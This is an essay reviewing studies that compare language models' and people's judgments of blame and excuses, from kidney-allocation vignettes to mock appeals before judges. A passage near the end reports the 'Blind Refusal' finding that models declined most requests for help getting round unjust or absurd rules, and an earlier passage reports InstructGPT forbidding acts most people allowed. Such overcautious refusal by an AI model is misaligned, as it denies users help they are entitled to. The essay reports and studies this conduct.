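Hosseini and colleagues also compare the two sets of vignettes. The models rated Patient B's responsibility for losing the kidney much as people did, but gave far lower ratings than people for fault in the same loss, and the researchers infer that the word "fault" lowers models' ratings. The gap could instead come from people judging more harshly when asked about fault. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the models' average is 0.48 for the responsibility of a patient who stopped and 0.47 for the fault of a patient who stopped and had known the risk, while people's averages are 0.54 and 0.70. The participants, the rating scales and some details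 of the story also changed between the experiments, so the wording may not be the cause.

### Who gets the kidney

When they had to allocate the kidney, 67.6% of people chose Patient A. Models with reasoning mode on chose Patient A in 9.4% of cases, and models without it in 24.7%. The models usually chose to decide at random, and they agreed much more strongly than people that it would be unfair to base the choice on Patient B's habit (5.6 against 3.9 out of 7).

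The models also gave the kidney to Patient A less often when the patients could not have known the risk (7.5% of cases across all configurations) than when they knew it (24.2%). Some models departed from the general pattern. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose Patient A, and GPT-5.4-mini chose Patient B about a fifth of the time. The models' preference for leaving the decision to chance also weakened, from 83% to 64% of choices, when they answered each question in a separate conversation.

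The models may still blame Patient B. Hosseini and colleagues examined written reasoning from five configurations in cases where a model rated the patient highly responsible but still chose at random. In 97% of these cases, the model acknowledged the patient's responsibility and then appealed to fairness. Written reasoning is not a perfect guide to how a model reached its answer, but the position is coherent, since a person can think a smoker is at fault and still object to a doctor acting on that judgment. The allocation result is therefore weak evidence about blame.

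### Intention and foresight in older models

Patient B harmed nobody else. An earlier comparison, *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023), covers harm to other people. It repeated eight human experiments on GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, all released in 2023 and long since superseded.

One of the experiments tests a common excuse, that the harm was only a side effect. A company's chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. He replies that he doesn't care about the environment and wants the profits. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. In the original experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, 82% of people said that the chairman harmed it intentionally. When the programme helped the environment instead, and the chairman cared just as little, only 23% said that he helped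 it intentionally.

Every valid response from GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro classified the harm as intentional, and none classified the help as intentional. Llama 2 showed a weaker version of the same asymmetry. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 also tended to assign the harmful chairman more blame than people did. The claim that he was not aiming at the harm was therefore an even weaker excuse with most of these models than it is with people.

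Repeated runs of one model vary little, so their unanimity is weaker evidence than it appears. The blame ratings are better evidence because they also show how far the averages moved.

Small open models show the asymmetry as well. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, had Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B rate from 0 to 10 how intentional the side effect was in each of 80 short stories. Half the side effects were harmful and half were helpful. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. After fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, all three models rated the harmful side effects as more intentional than the helpful ones. Before fine-tuning, the two sets of ratings largely overlapped. These are small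 models from 2023 and 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how large the effect is in a model such as GPT-5.5.

Both Bill and the chairman know exactly what will happen, so these stories do not test ignorance. They are still relevant to it because they show models basing blame on what the agent foresaw, even when the agent had no wish to do harm. A model that assigns blame this way should be hard on the chairman and easy on a smoker who foresaw nothing. The 2023 models roughly fit the prediction for the chairman, and the 2026 models roughly fit the one for the smoker.

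### Carelessness and bad luck

Suppose two friends drive home equally drunk. One hits a pedestrian and the other gets home safely. People often judge the unlucky driver more harshly, partly because knowing about the accident makes them think it was always likely. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, studied this tendency in ten experiments with 2,043 participants. The experiments change the outcome but not the agent's conduct, so they measure how much blame depends on luck rather than on the agent's state of mind. The more it depends on luck, the less a good excuse can reduce blame for someone who causes serious harm.

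Almeida and colleagues repeated two of these experiments. In one, each participant estimated how probable harm was, then learned of either a neutral or a bad outcome. The researchers measured the effect of the outcome with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the ratings. The largest effect among people was 0.83. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, the effects on judgments of probability, recklessness, negligence, blame and punishment ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. Gemini Pro gave too few valid answers to measure the effect.

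Some of that difference arises because the models' answers were repetitive. On average, their ratings had little more than half the spread of people's (0.88 against 1.62), which would inflate Cohen's d by a factor of about 1.8 even if the averages moved equally far. That could explain an effect of 1.43 but hardly one of 5.97, so the outcome did affect the judgments of at least some of the 2023 models more than it affects people's.

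In the other experiment, participants saw both outcomes before judging either. For people, this made most of the differences small, except those in blame and punishment. Similarly, GPT-4 no longer rated the agent as significantly more negligent or reckless when harm followed, but it still assigned more blame and punishment. For Claude 2.1, the outcome still had a large effect on all four judgments.

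| Claude 2.1's judgment | Effect of a bad outcome, one outcome shown (Cohen's d) | Effect of a bad outcome, both shown (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent had reason to expect harm | 5.97 | 1.76 |
| Recklessness | 5.21 | 1.92 |
| Negligence | 5.77 | 1.73 |
| Blame | 4.47 | 6.37 |
| Punishment | 2.86 | 5.62 |

When Claude 2.1 saw both outcomes, its judgments of the agent's carelessness became more consistent, but its judgments of blame became less so. Seeing both outcomes made nearly every effect larger in Llama 2. Results from any one of these models predicted results from the others poorly.

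This severity seems at odds with the leniency in the kidney study. One possible reason is that more than two years of development separate the two sets of models. Another is that the stories differ in how much negligence they suggest. Nobes et al. (2023) found that people blame accidental agents more after a bad outcome mainly because they come to see them as more negligent. The hindsight stories allow that inference, because the agent ran a risk and might have known better. In the kidney vignette, neither the patient nor the neighbours had an easy way of knowing, so there is little negligence to infer. The same model could therefore be severe in the hindsight stories and lenient in the kidney vignette. Giving the hindsight stories to the models from the kidney study would show whether the models' age or the stories' content explains the contrast.

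Nie and colleagues included the agent's awareness as a factor only in their 144 stories about causation, where the question was whether someone caused an outcome. None of the five factors in their moral dilemmas concerned what the agent knew. An effect of awareness in this data would therefore mean that an unaware agent seems less of a cause, which is different from seeming less to blame. GPT-4 agreed with people on the causal stories more often than the other models did, but its agreement was only 43%, with yes, no and ambiguous as the possible answers.

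### Whether the leniency extends beyond medicine

Hosseini and colleagues suggest that models are applying informed consent, the principle in medical ethics that patients must understand the risks of a treatment before they agree to it. If so, the leniency may be specific to medical conversations, and models might show much less of it towards a careless driver or a bank clerk.

The principle fits the case only loosely, since nobody prescribed the cigarettes. The models' ratings more closely resemble the much older condition that people are responsible only for what they understood or could have understood, which applies equally well to the cases about poisoned stew and kidneys. Medicine also has a norm against blaming patients for their illnesses. This could explain why the models' fault ratings start 1.35 points below people's even for a patient who knew the risk. It does not explain why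 the ratings fall so steeply when the patient did not know, because the norm should apply to the informed smoker too.

Hosseini and colleagues found the same steep fall when they changed the condition to lung cancer or a worn hip, though they had no human ratings for comparison. The models still held smokers responsible to differing degrees. On a five-point scale, they rated smokers' responsibility for the condition at 3.77 for kidney disease and 3.63 for lung cancer, but only 1.75 for the hip, which smoking had not damaged. This strengthens the result within medicine, but all three cases involve a patient, a doctor and a scarce treatment, so they cannot show whether it holds in other settings.

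People may give ignorance more weight in other settings. Chan and colleagues point out that legal categories such as recklessness and negligence were developed for harm to others, and that it is less clear whether they suit people who harm themselves. Surveys they cite found that non-lawyers often distinguish these categories in criminal cases. Ignorance also matters a great deal when people judge someone who mistakes poison for sugar and makes a friend sick. The flat human ratings may therefore be specific to smokers, drinkers and drug users, whom people tend to hold responsible regardless of what they had read about the risk to their kidneys. A model that reduced blame for ignorance by the same large amount in every case would seem much more forgiving than people in the transplant vignettes, but would judge the poisoning much as people do.

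Some experiments on carelessness cannot help to settle this. *The Generative Reasonable Person*, a 2025 replication of human research on negligence, had seven models judge accidents that people had already judged. It tested whether it is more reasonable to skip an expensive precaution or to do what everyone else does, which concerns the standard of care and not what the agent could have known.

Results from older models offer little reassurance that a large discount would carry over to subtler cases. Schröder and colleagues found that people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models they tested rated the two campaigns as about equally moral. The descriptions of the two campaigns differed by a single word. Real excuses are seldom spelled out as fully as in the kidney study, where a whole paragraph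 explains what the patients knew, what they could have learned and what their neighbours knew.

A better test would move the three levels of knowledge into an ordinary accident. The cook who seasons a stew with poison could know what is in the jar, could have found out by smelling it, or could have had no way to tell. People and models would each read one version and rate how likely it is that she really did not know. If informed consent explains the models' leniency, their extra leniency compared with people should shrink in this story. If models are instead more ready than people to believe what a story tells them, they should be more lenient only than people who doubt the cook's ignorance, and the gap should close once everyone accepts that she had no way of knowing.

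## Coercion, necessity, provocation and hardship in controlled scenarios

In the kidney vignettes, people and models rated the same patient's fault with and without the excuse. Studies of other mitigating circumstances mostly measure something slightly different, such as whether an act is judged acceptable or what the model would do itself, so their results are less direct evidence about blame. Coercion has the most data.

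### Five facts about each agent

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues published a benchmark of 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame and tested 32 models on it in Chinese and English. Nearly two-thirds of the questions are about vignettes the researchers wrote. The rest are about conflicts that Reddit users described, which a language model condensed into short stories.

The benchmark records five facts about each agent.

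| Fact | Present if the agent | Excuse if absent |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | did the act deliberately | Accident |
| Voluntariness | acted free of coercion, orders and pressure | Coercion |
| Foreknowledge | knew, or should have foreseen, what would happen | Ignorance |
| Controllability | was practically able to prevent the harm | Incapacity |
| Obligation | had a duty to prevent the harm | No duty |

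This definition of voluntariness rules out much more than acts done under duress. A person who obeys a superior acts under constraint even if nobody has made a threat. Anna, whose son is in danger, and an office junior who follows a manager's instructions would both count as lacking voluntariness, though Anna has a far better excuse.

The vignettes follow 11 templates, with events ranging from a traffic accident to a military strike. In some, the people have no special ties, while in others one person supervises another or orders pass down a chain of command.

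### The artillery exercise

In one chain-of-command vignette, set during an artillery exercise, a general orders a strike on one of two abandoned buildings, A or B, and lets a platoon leader choose which. Workers are cleaning inside A. The platoon leader and the soldier who will carry out the order know this, but the general does not. The platoon leader orders a strike on A anyway, the soldier carries it out, and the strike injures the workers.

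The model then gives each of the three a rating for responsibility and a separate one for blame, choosing from "high", "medium", "low" and "no".

All three contributed to the injuries, but their excuses differ. The general can plead ignorance, although an observer may wonder whether the general should have checked the buildings before ordering a strike. The platoon leader has no obvious excuse, having known about the workers and been able to choose B. The soldier also knew about the workers but was following an order.

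Other versions of the story change what each person knew and could have prevented. None changes whether the soldier is under orders, because all 11 templates fix voluntariness according to the agent's role. The benchmark therefore has no pair of stories that differ only in whether the agent is coerced. Comparing the soldier with the platoon leader does not isolate coercion, because they also differ in rank, duties and who picked the building.

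### Agreement with two experts

Two experts in social psychology supplied the human answers. They agreed on 86.8% of the original 8,800 questions, and Yu and colleagues discarded the rest. Every remaining question therefore has a clear answer, but this probably removes many of the cases where it is hardest to say how much an excuse should reduce blame.

The experts treated responsibility and blame differently. They answered "no" to 8% of the vignette questions about responsibility and 25% of those about blame, so they often considered someone partly responsible for an outcome without blaming them for it.

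Grok-4.3 agreed with the experts most. Averaged over both kinds of question and four ways of prompting, it chose the same label as the experts 58.00% of the time. Its rank correlation with them was 0.627, where 1 means the model always ranks the people in a story in the same order as the experts and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

Most models matched the experts less often on blame than on responsibility. The averages across all 32 models were 39.8% for blame and 43.1% for responsibility. Yu and colleagues suggest that blame is harder to judge because it requires weighing moral severity and mitigating circumstances.

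The mix of labels is a simpler explanation for the lower score on blame. The experts answered "high" to 43% of the responsibility questions but only 32% of the blame questions, so a program that always answered "high" would also score lower on blame. The average model is no better than that program on responsibility and eight points better on blame. That lower score is therefore poor evidence that models mishandle excuses.

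The averages also include some very small models, one of which matched fewer than 15% of the responsibility labels. The nine models accessed through commercial services averaged 54.5% on responsibility and 52.6% on blame, but Grok-4.3 did better on blame (60.0%) than on responsibility (56.0%). Several of the nine, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, are small models for their families, so the strongest models of late 2026 may agree with the experts more.

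Models were better at ranking people by blame than by responsibility, with average correlations of 0.400 and 0.348. But a model may still rank everyone correctly if it lowers its rating by one level for following orders when the experts lower theirs by two.

### People acting under orders

Yu and colleagues also report how often each model matched the experts for agents who acted freely and for agents who acted under constraint. The table gives the percentages for five models.

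| Model | Responsibility: free | Responsibility: constrained | Blame: free | Blame: constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 66.6 | 56.6 | 62.9 | 60.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.4 | 56.0 | 59.6 | 57.1 |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 64.0 | 52.9 | 58.1 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.1 | 59.2 | 55.7 | 56.2 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 68.6 | 57.1 | 52.5 | 56.1 |

These models did about as well on blame with constrained agents as with free ones, but 10 to 12 points worse on responsibility. Perhaps they lower responsibility as much as blame for someone under orders, as the models in the kidney study did for smokers who did not know the risk.

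The percentages can't show whether models blame coerced people too much, as the hypothesis predicts, because they count only exact matches. A model that answers "low" is too harsh if the experts clear the soldier of blame and too lenient if they answer "medium", but both count as the same error.

Even a consistent lean towards harshness would be hard to interpret, because the experts had more guidance than the models. They were told to consider excuses and mitigating circumstances, and that a person who did not foresee the outcome or did not act voluntarily might be responsible but less to blame. Most of the models' prompts contained only the story, the question and the four possible answers, so the difference in instructions may explain some of the disagreement.

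Yu and colleagues wrote a simple rule that calculates blame from the five facts and lowers it sharply when an agent lacked foreknowledge or voluntariness. On blame in the chain-of-command stories, the rule matched the experts on 50% of the questions in its test sets, a higher score than six of the nine commercial models achieved. The comparison favours the rule, which received the five facts already labelled, while the models had to work them out from the story. Still, the result suggests that a fixed reduction in blame for acting under orders can reproduce many of the experts' answers.

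### Trying hard but being weak

GPT-5-mini's agreement with the experts about blame depended much more on whether the agent could have prevented the harm. It matched them for 55% of agents who could have and 37% of those who could not. Again, it is unknown whether the model assigned too much or too little blame when it erred, but an experiment on older models shows one way they can misjudge limited capacity.

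Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, used a fictional game show in which two contestants try to lift a box together. Each contestant has a strength from 1 to 10 and puts in some percentage of full effort:

force = strength × effort

Two contestants try to lift a box together and fail if their combined force is less than its weight. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 rated how much each contestant was to blame for a failure on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had judged the same 55 combinations of strength, effort and weight in an earlier experiment.

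Suppose the box weighs 9 and the contestants have strengths of 3 and 6. Both put in half their effort, producing forces of 1.5 and 3, so the box stays on the floor. A judge who looks only at force will blame the weaker contestant more because she contributed less, while one who looks at effort will blame both equally.

A third approach is to ask what would have happened if one of them had tried harder. Even at full effort, neither could have lifted the box without more help from the other, since the weaker contestant would have brought the total to 6 and the stronger to 7.5. So this approach also gives them equal blame.

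The researchers chose cases in which the contestants matched on strength, effort or force, which separates the three approaches.

| Contestants have the same | Whom people blame more | Whom the models blame more |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Neither | The weaker one |
| Force | The stronger one, who tried less | Neither |
| Strength | The one who tried less | The one who tried less (GPT-4o-mini: neither) |

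People excused contestants for being weak but not for being lazy. The models mostly judged contestants by how much force they produced, so they blamed a weak contestant more than a partner who tried equally hard. A formula that combined actual effort with what more effort could have achieved correlated at 0.92 with people's blame ratings. For all three models, the formula based on force alone fit best overall.

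High agreement with people on credit hid this difference. When the pair lifted the box, GPT-4's credit ratings correlated with people's at 0.90. When the pair failed, the correlation for blame was 0.46 for GPT-4 and slightly negative for GPT-4o-mini.

This experiment supports the hypothesis most clearly of those on these excuses, because people and models rated blame for the same cases and the models did not make an allowance that people made. But it is a narrow test. Failing to lift a box harms nobody and breaks no moral rule, and "blame" for losing a game may mean little more than having caused the loss. All three models were OpenAI models from 2024. Xiang and colleagues suggest that models might judge more as people do if the prompt stressed the importance of effort, for instance by saying that the contestants will work together again.

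### The threat to Hank's son

*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a matched test of duress, though it tests whether language models judge an act acceptable, not how much blame they assign. In one set of vignettes, a stranger asks a man named Hank to damage his neighbour's property, with damage ranging from painting the mailbox blue to demolishing the house. In some versions, the stranger offers Hank between $100 and $1 million. In others, the stranger will shoot Hank's son if Hank refuses.

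The researchers paired the same kinds of damage with each inducement, so the threat can be compared directly with a bribe. Sixty people judged each case. 87% thought it acceptable for Hank to paint over a mural by the neighbour's daughter when the stranger threatened the boy, and 3% thought it acceptable for him to break all the neighbour's windows when the stranger offered him $100.

Hank is under duress, but the question is whether the threat justifies painting over the mural. People who say he may do it presumably think a child's life matters more than a painting, which is an argument from necessity. Those who disagree could still decline to blame him.

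The property cases belong to a set of 148 vignettes about breaking rules. The other rules forbid jumping a queue and cannonballing into a pool at a summer camp. In 39% of the vignettes, most people allowed the exception. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, gave the majority's answer 64% of the time, barely better than the 61% it would have scored by always forbidding the act. In 98.5% of its errors, it forbade something most people allowed.

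On the property cases, InstructGPT scored almost the same as a program that always answers no, so the model probably made little or no allowance for the threat to Hank's son. Its explanations also suggest this, since 79% of them quoted the rule without mentioning the special circumstances.

Even in 2022, strictness was not a general feature of language models. RoBERTa-large and ALBERT-xxlarge, two older systems, allowed nearly everything, and almost none of their errors came from being too strict.

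### Queue-jumpers and necessity

Some of the exceptions in these vignettes don't rest on necessity. Many of the queue-jumping cases come from *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), in which Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about queues at a deli, an airport and a bathroom. In the vignettes that Jin and colleagues used, 88% of people would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar go first, but only 5% would do the same for a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours.

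The diabetic can justify skipping the queue by necessity. Awad and colleagues think it is probably also acceptable for a customer who has dropped his soup spoon to skip the queue for another, even though he has no such need. He has already waited once, and nobody would mind if everyone in his position did the same. They argue that people make exceptions partly by weighing benefits against drawbacks and partly by asking what everyone could agree to. A model that recognises emergencies could still do badly on these vignettes if it misses what everyone could agree to.

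More recent evidence suggests that models do respond to necessity. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which the model must choose whether to break a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers then changed one aspect of the story by spelling out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or turning a stranger into someone close, such as a family member.

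Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule with the added detail, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that were strict without the detail shifted about as much as lenient ones, so strictness did not predict a failure to respond to it.

People shifted by similar amounts but for somewhat different reasons. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, making the victim someone close raised the preference for breaking the rule by 12 points, vivid suffering raised it by 11, and spelling out the consequences raised it by 8. For most models, spelling out the consequences had the largest effect. If this carries over to blame, models may give Anna full credit for preventing an injury but make less allowance than people do for the child being her own. With so few people and dilemmas, however, the order of the three human effects could be due to chance.

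The experiment also measures only part of the effect of necessity, because the original hostage story already gives a good reason for breaking the rule and the added wording only makes that reason more prominent. Measuring the full effect would require comparing the story with a version in which the hostages could escape without anyone being killed.

The researchers asked models which action they would choose, but a model can refuse to do something without blaming another person for doing it. *Blind Refusal* (2026) shows how much models' judgment and conduct can differ. Models from seven families declined 75% of requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or otherwise lacked authority, even when their own answers discussed what was wrong with the rule. These refusals may reflect caution about assisting users, so they are weak evidence of how models would judge a person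 who had broken such a rule.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

In the strong version of Bill's story, refusing to shoot would not have saved Frank. One study examines this reason for leniency in a case where the agent faces no threat.

For *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4 fill in templates for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, an architect named Noor can renovate a city park, which will improve it but deprive residents of the space for a while. The harm is avoidable in one version, where the park stays open if she does nothing, and unavoidable in the other, where the city has ordered construction and residents will lose the space whatever she does.

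A hundred people judged whether acts like Noor's were permissible and whether the agent intended the harm. They rated unavoidable harm 0.24 points more permissible and 0.33 points less intentional than avoidable harm. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both from 2023, also rated unavoidable harm as more permissible and less intentional.

However, the effect among people was small. The scenarios involved only mild harm because the researchers had found that severe harm could mask the effects of the other factors. It is unclear whether models would make the same allowance for Bill. Some of the leniency towards Noor may also come from thinking that she did not mean to deprive anyone of the park, since the ratings of intention were lower.

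### Provocation and hardship

The evidence is thinnest for provocation, poverty and a hard childhood. A limited search, focused on duress and rule-breaking, found no experiment that varies only one of these factors and presents the same cases to people and models, though such experiments may exist.

None of the eight scenario types in the benchmark by Yu and colleagues concerns provocation or poverty, and its five facts would be a poor guide to either. A man who punches someone for insulting his dying mother acts deliberately, knows that the punch will hurt and could have walked away. Unless the insult counts as pressure on his choice, all five facts are the same for him as for a man who punches a stranger for fun.

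Models that assign blame mainly by what the agent knew and intended might therefore give provocation too little weight, even if they readily reduce blame for ignorance. They might also interpret the man's anger as a wish for revenge and blame him more. These are only predictions, but they show why we can't assume that the results on ignorance apply to other excuses.

How a model learns about the provocation could also matter. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers added persuasive language to people's accounts of their own actions, self-critical additions led models to blame the narrator more, and self-justifying ones tended to backfire. If the man who threw the punch tells the story and insists he had every right to be angry, a model may discount his account because it sounds self-serving.

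The effect of poverty on blame is hard to isolate because poverty often comes with necessity. In the Heinz dilemma, a man steals a drug he cannot afford to save his dying wife. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), all eight models called the theft justified when pressed to decide. But their answers may have little to do with Heinz's poverty, since his wife will die without the drug. The models' training data also probably includes many discussions of the dilemma, which could have influenced their answers.

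A thief who grew up poor but now has enough money cannot plead necessity, as Heinz can. If a judge still blames him less, it must be because of his upbringing, which Robinson and colleagues consider relevant to how blameworthy he is. His upbringing does not change what he took, what he knew or what else he could have done, so a model could describe every detail of the theft correctly and still give his upbringing no weight.

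## Mock trials: sympathetic defendants and defendants' statements

Courts hear many facts about defendants besides their upbringing. A defendant may be sorry, may have done good work since the offense, or may make a good impression. Mock trials test whether such facts change a decision when they appear in a full case file with evidence and legal argument. They are more like real trials than vignettes are, but they measure verdicts and sentences instead of blame, and the facts they vary are often not excuses.

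### A general's appeal

During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Momčilo Perišić, the highest-ranking officer in the Army of Yugoslavia, gave substantial support to a Bosnian Serb army that attacked Muslim civilians. An international tribunal convicted him of aiding and abetting that army's crimes. Its appeals chamber overturned the conviction in 2013 because the prosecution had not proved that he "specifically directed" his aid towards those crimes.

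Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, turned this appeal into an experiment with 31 US federal judges. They replaced Perišić with one of two invented defendants. Ante Horvat, a Croat, deeply regrets the violence and became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission after the war. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, ridicules the tribunal and shows no remorse. Each judge also received one of two real precedents, which either held that the prosecution must prove specific direction, favouring reversal of the conviction, or held that it need not, favouring upholding it.

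The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rates at which they upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45 percent. Law professors had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant's character. Spamann and Klöhn then gave the case to 91 students at elite US law schools. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024), they report that the students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

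Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, the same appeal 100 times, with 25 runs for each combination of defendant and precedent. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. Its percentages are calculated from the differences and regression results that Posner and Saran report, so some may be off by a percentage point.

| Precedent favours | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
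|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The judges' figures come from a corrected version of the data, which changes the votes of three judges whose written reasons contradicted them.

When the precedent favoured conviction, GPT-4o upheld the sympathetic Horvat's conviction every time, 60 percentage points more often than the judges did. In the other three rows, its rate was within 16 points of theirs.

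In Posner and Saran's regression, replacing Horvat with Vuković raised the rate at which judges upheld the conviction by 35 percentage points, but lowered GPT-4o's rate by about 6 points. The interaction term, which measures the difference between these two effects, is −0.41. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.71 to −0.11, so the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

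Almost all of that difference comes from the first row. Judging from the percentages, that row covers only ten judges, four of whom upheld the conviction. When the precedent favoured reversal, the judges treated the two men almost alike. Judges also upheld Horvat's conviction less often when the precedent supported it than when the precedent opposed it, which neither law nor sympathy can explain. Posner and Saran suspect that the small sample is the reason. If chance lowered the 40% figure, it also exaggerated the effect of sympathy.

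A larger experiment gives the judges' result some support. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) gave 299 judges from seven countries an international criminal appeal, again with a sympathetic or an unsympathetic defendant. They barely detected an effect of precedent, and estimated that it was smaller than the effect of the defendant's legally irrelevant attributes.

GPT-4o upheld nearly every conviction when the precedent favoured doing so, so a ceiling effect may have hidden any influence of sympathy. When the precedent favoured reversal, the rate had more room to vary, yet GPT-4o upheld the remorseful man's conviction slightly more often than the unrepentant man's. A ceiling effect therefore can't fully explain why no sympathy effect appeared.

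### Remorse after the crime

Horvat's regret and work for reconciliation came after the crimes, so under Robinson and colleagues' distinction they are relevant to his punishment but not his blame. However, the appeal was about whether guilt requires specific direction, not about punishment, and Posner and Saran treat the defendant's character as legally irrelevant to that question.

So a judge who weighed every excuse properly could still treat the two men identically. Horvat's remorse did not affect GPT-4o's decision, but this is no evidence that the decision would also have been unaffected by a threat to shoot his family if he withheld the supplies.

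The two men also differ in nationality, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of remorse either. Some judges may have been reacting to the officer being a Serb rather than to his lack of remorse.

### Whether the summaries hid the sympathetic details

The trial judgment was about 164,000 words long and the precedent about 37,000, more than GPT-4o could process at once, so Posner and Saran had it summarise both first. They suggest that the summaries probably left out the subtle details that made one defendant sympathetic and the other not.

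This explanation does not fit their own account of the materials. The details appeared only in the statement of agreed facts and in each side's briefs, and GPT-4o received those word for word. The documents that were summarized did not contain the details, so summarizing can hardly have removed them.

Posner and Saran suspect the summaries because sympathy effects did appear in some later models that read every document in full. They ran most models at two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. In the table, "present" means the model upheld the unsympathetic man's conviction more often, as the judges did, and "reversed" means it upheld the sympathetic man's more often.

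| Model | Documents | Sympathy effect at temperature 0.7 | Sympathy effect at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Summarised | None | None |
| o4-mini | Summarised | None | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Summarised | None | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Full | None | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Full | Reversed | None |
| Llama 4 Scout | Full | Present | Present |
| GPT-4.1 | Full | None | Present |

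Only Llama 4 Scout showed the same effect at both temperatures. A small change in randomness removed the effect in Gemini 2.5 Pro and produced one in GPT-4.1, so those two results look more like noise than settled tendencies. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model in the table, processed all the material and showed no effect.

The models that responded to sympathy also did so in different cases from the judges. Sympathy affected the judges' decisions when the precedent favoured conviction, but the models almost always upheld the conviction in those cases, so sympathy affected their decisions mainly when the precedent favoured reversal. A model can therefore share the judges' overall preference for the remorseful man without deciding individual cases as they do.

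### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) moved from a war crimes appeal, which is far from a judge's ordinary work, to a routine civil case. They gave GPT-5 the complete file so that no details were lost in a summary. The case comes from an experiment with 61 federal judges in Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters – Less Than We Thought* (2022).

Gary Rodgers is driving his friend Beatrice Parker when they crash, and she is severely injured. A court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law does not, so the judge must decide which state's law applies. If the case is heard in Wyoming, the judge must follow a firm rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In South Dakota, the judge follows a looser standard and applies the law of the state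 with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experimenters intended to be the state where both friends lived.

The experimenters made either Parker or Rodgers the more sympathetic party by changing details such as whether someone was a paramedic or a drug dealer, or whether they cared for a sick aunt or worked as a bouncer. None of these details affects who caused the crash or which law applies.

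GPT-5 chose the legally expected state in all 200 runs, while the judges did so in 52% of their decisions. Sympathy had no statistically significant effect on the judges, GPT-5 or any of the seven other models. The seven included Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1, which had shown sympathy effects in the war crimes case.

The effect for the judges was not statistically significant, but the data are consistent with both no effect and one as large as that in the war crimes case. The regression estimate is that judges were 21 percentage points more likely to apply the cap when Rodgers, who would have to pay, was the sympathetic party. The confidence interval runs from 9 points less likely to 52 points more likely.

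The judges may have cared more about Parker's injuries than about anyone's character. They applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law required it in 46%, and they avoided it more under South Dakota's looser standard than under Wyoming's rule. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. Three older models, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, also tended to avoid the cap, which seemed to be the fairer outcome. The two strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, applied it whenever the law required it.

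Those two models' perfect scores depend on the experimenters' view of the law. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard always selects the state where both parties live. One judge applied Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and all of Parker's treatment took place there, and they think this may have been a legitimate use of discretion rather than a mistake.

### Formalism and realism

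Legal scholars call a judge who decides by legal rules alone a formalist. Realists hold that judges also respond to morality, policy and the people in front of them, and many realists think judges should. By that definition of a formalist, GPT-4o decided the war crimes appeal as a formalist, and GPT-5 did the same in the accident case.

Formalism has advantages for a defendant. Whether Vuković's conviction is sound should not depend on whether he is pleasant. None of the judges mentioned the defendant's character in their written reasons, so if it influenced them, the parties had no chance to challenge it. Posner and Saran also cite a study of bail in New York, where the law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. A statistical model predicted that risk better than the judges did, and following it could have cut the jailing rate by 41.9% with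 no increase in crime.

Legal realists reply that legislators can't foresee every case, and that a judge who never departs from a rule will sometimes reach an absurd or cruel result. On this view, GPT-5's perfect score shows a lack of judgment. Posner leans toward this view, partly because GPT-4o decided the appeal much as the students did. In an April 2026 lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he asked the audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

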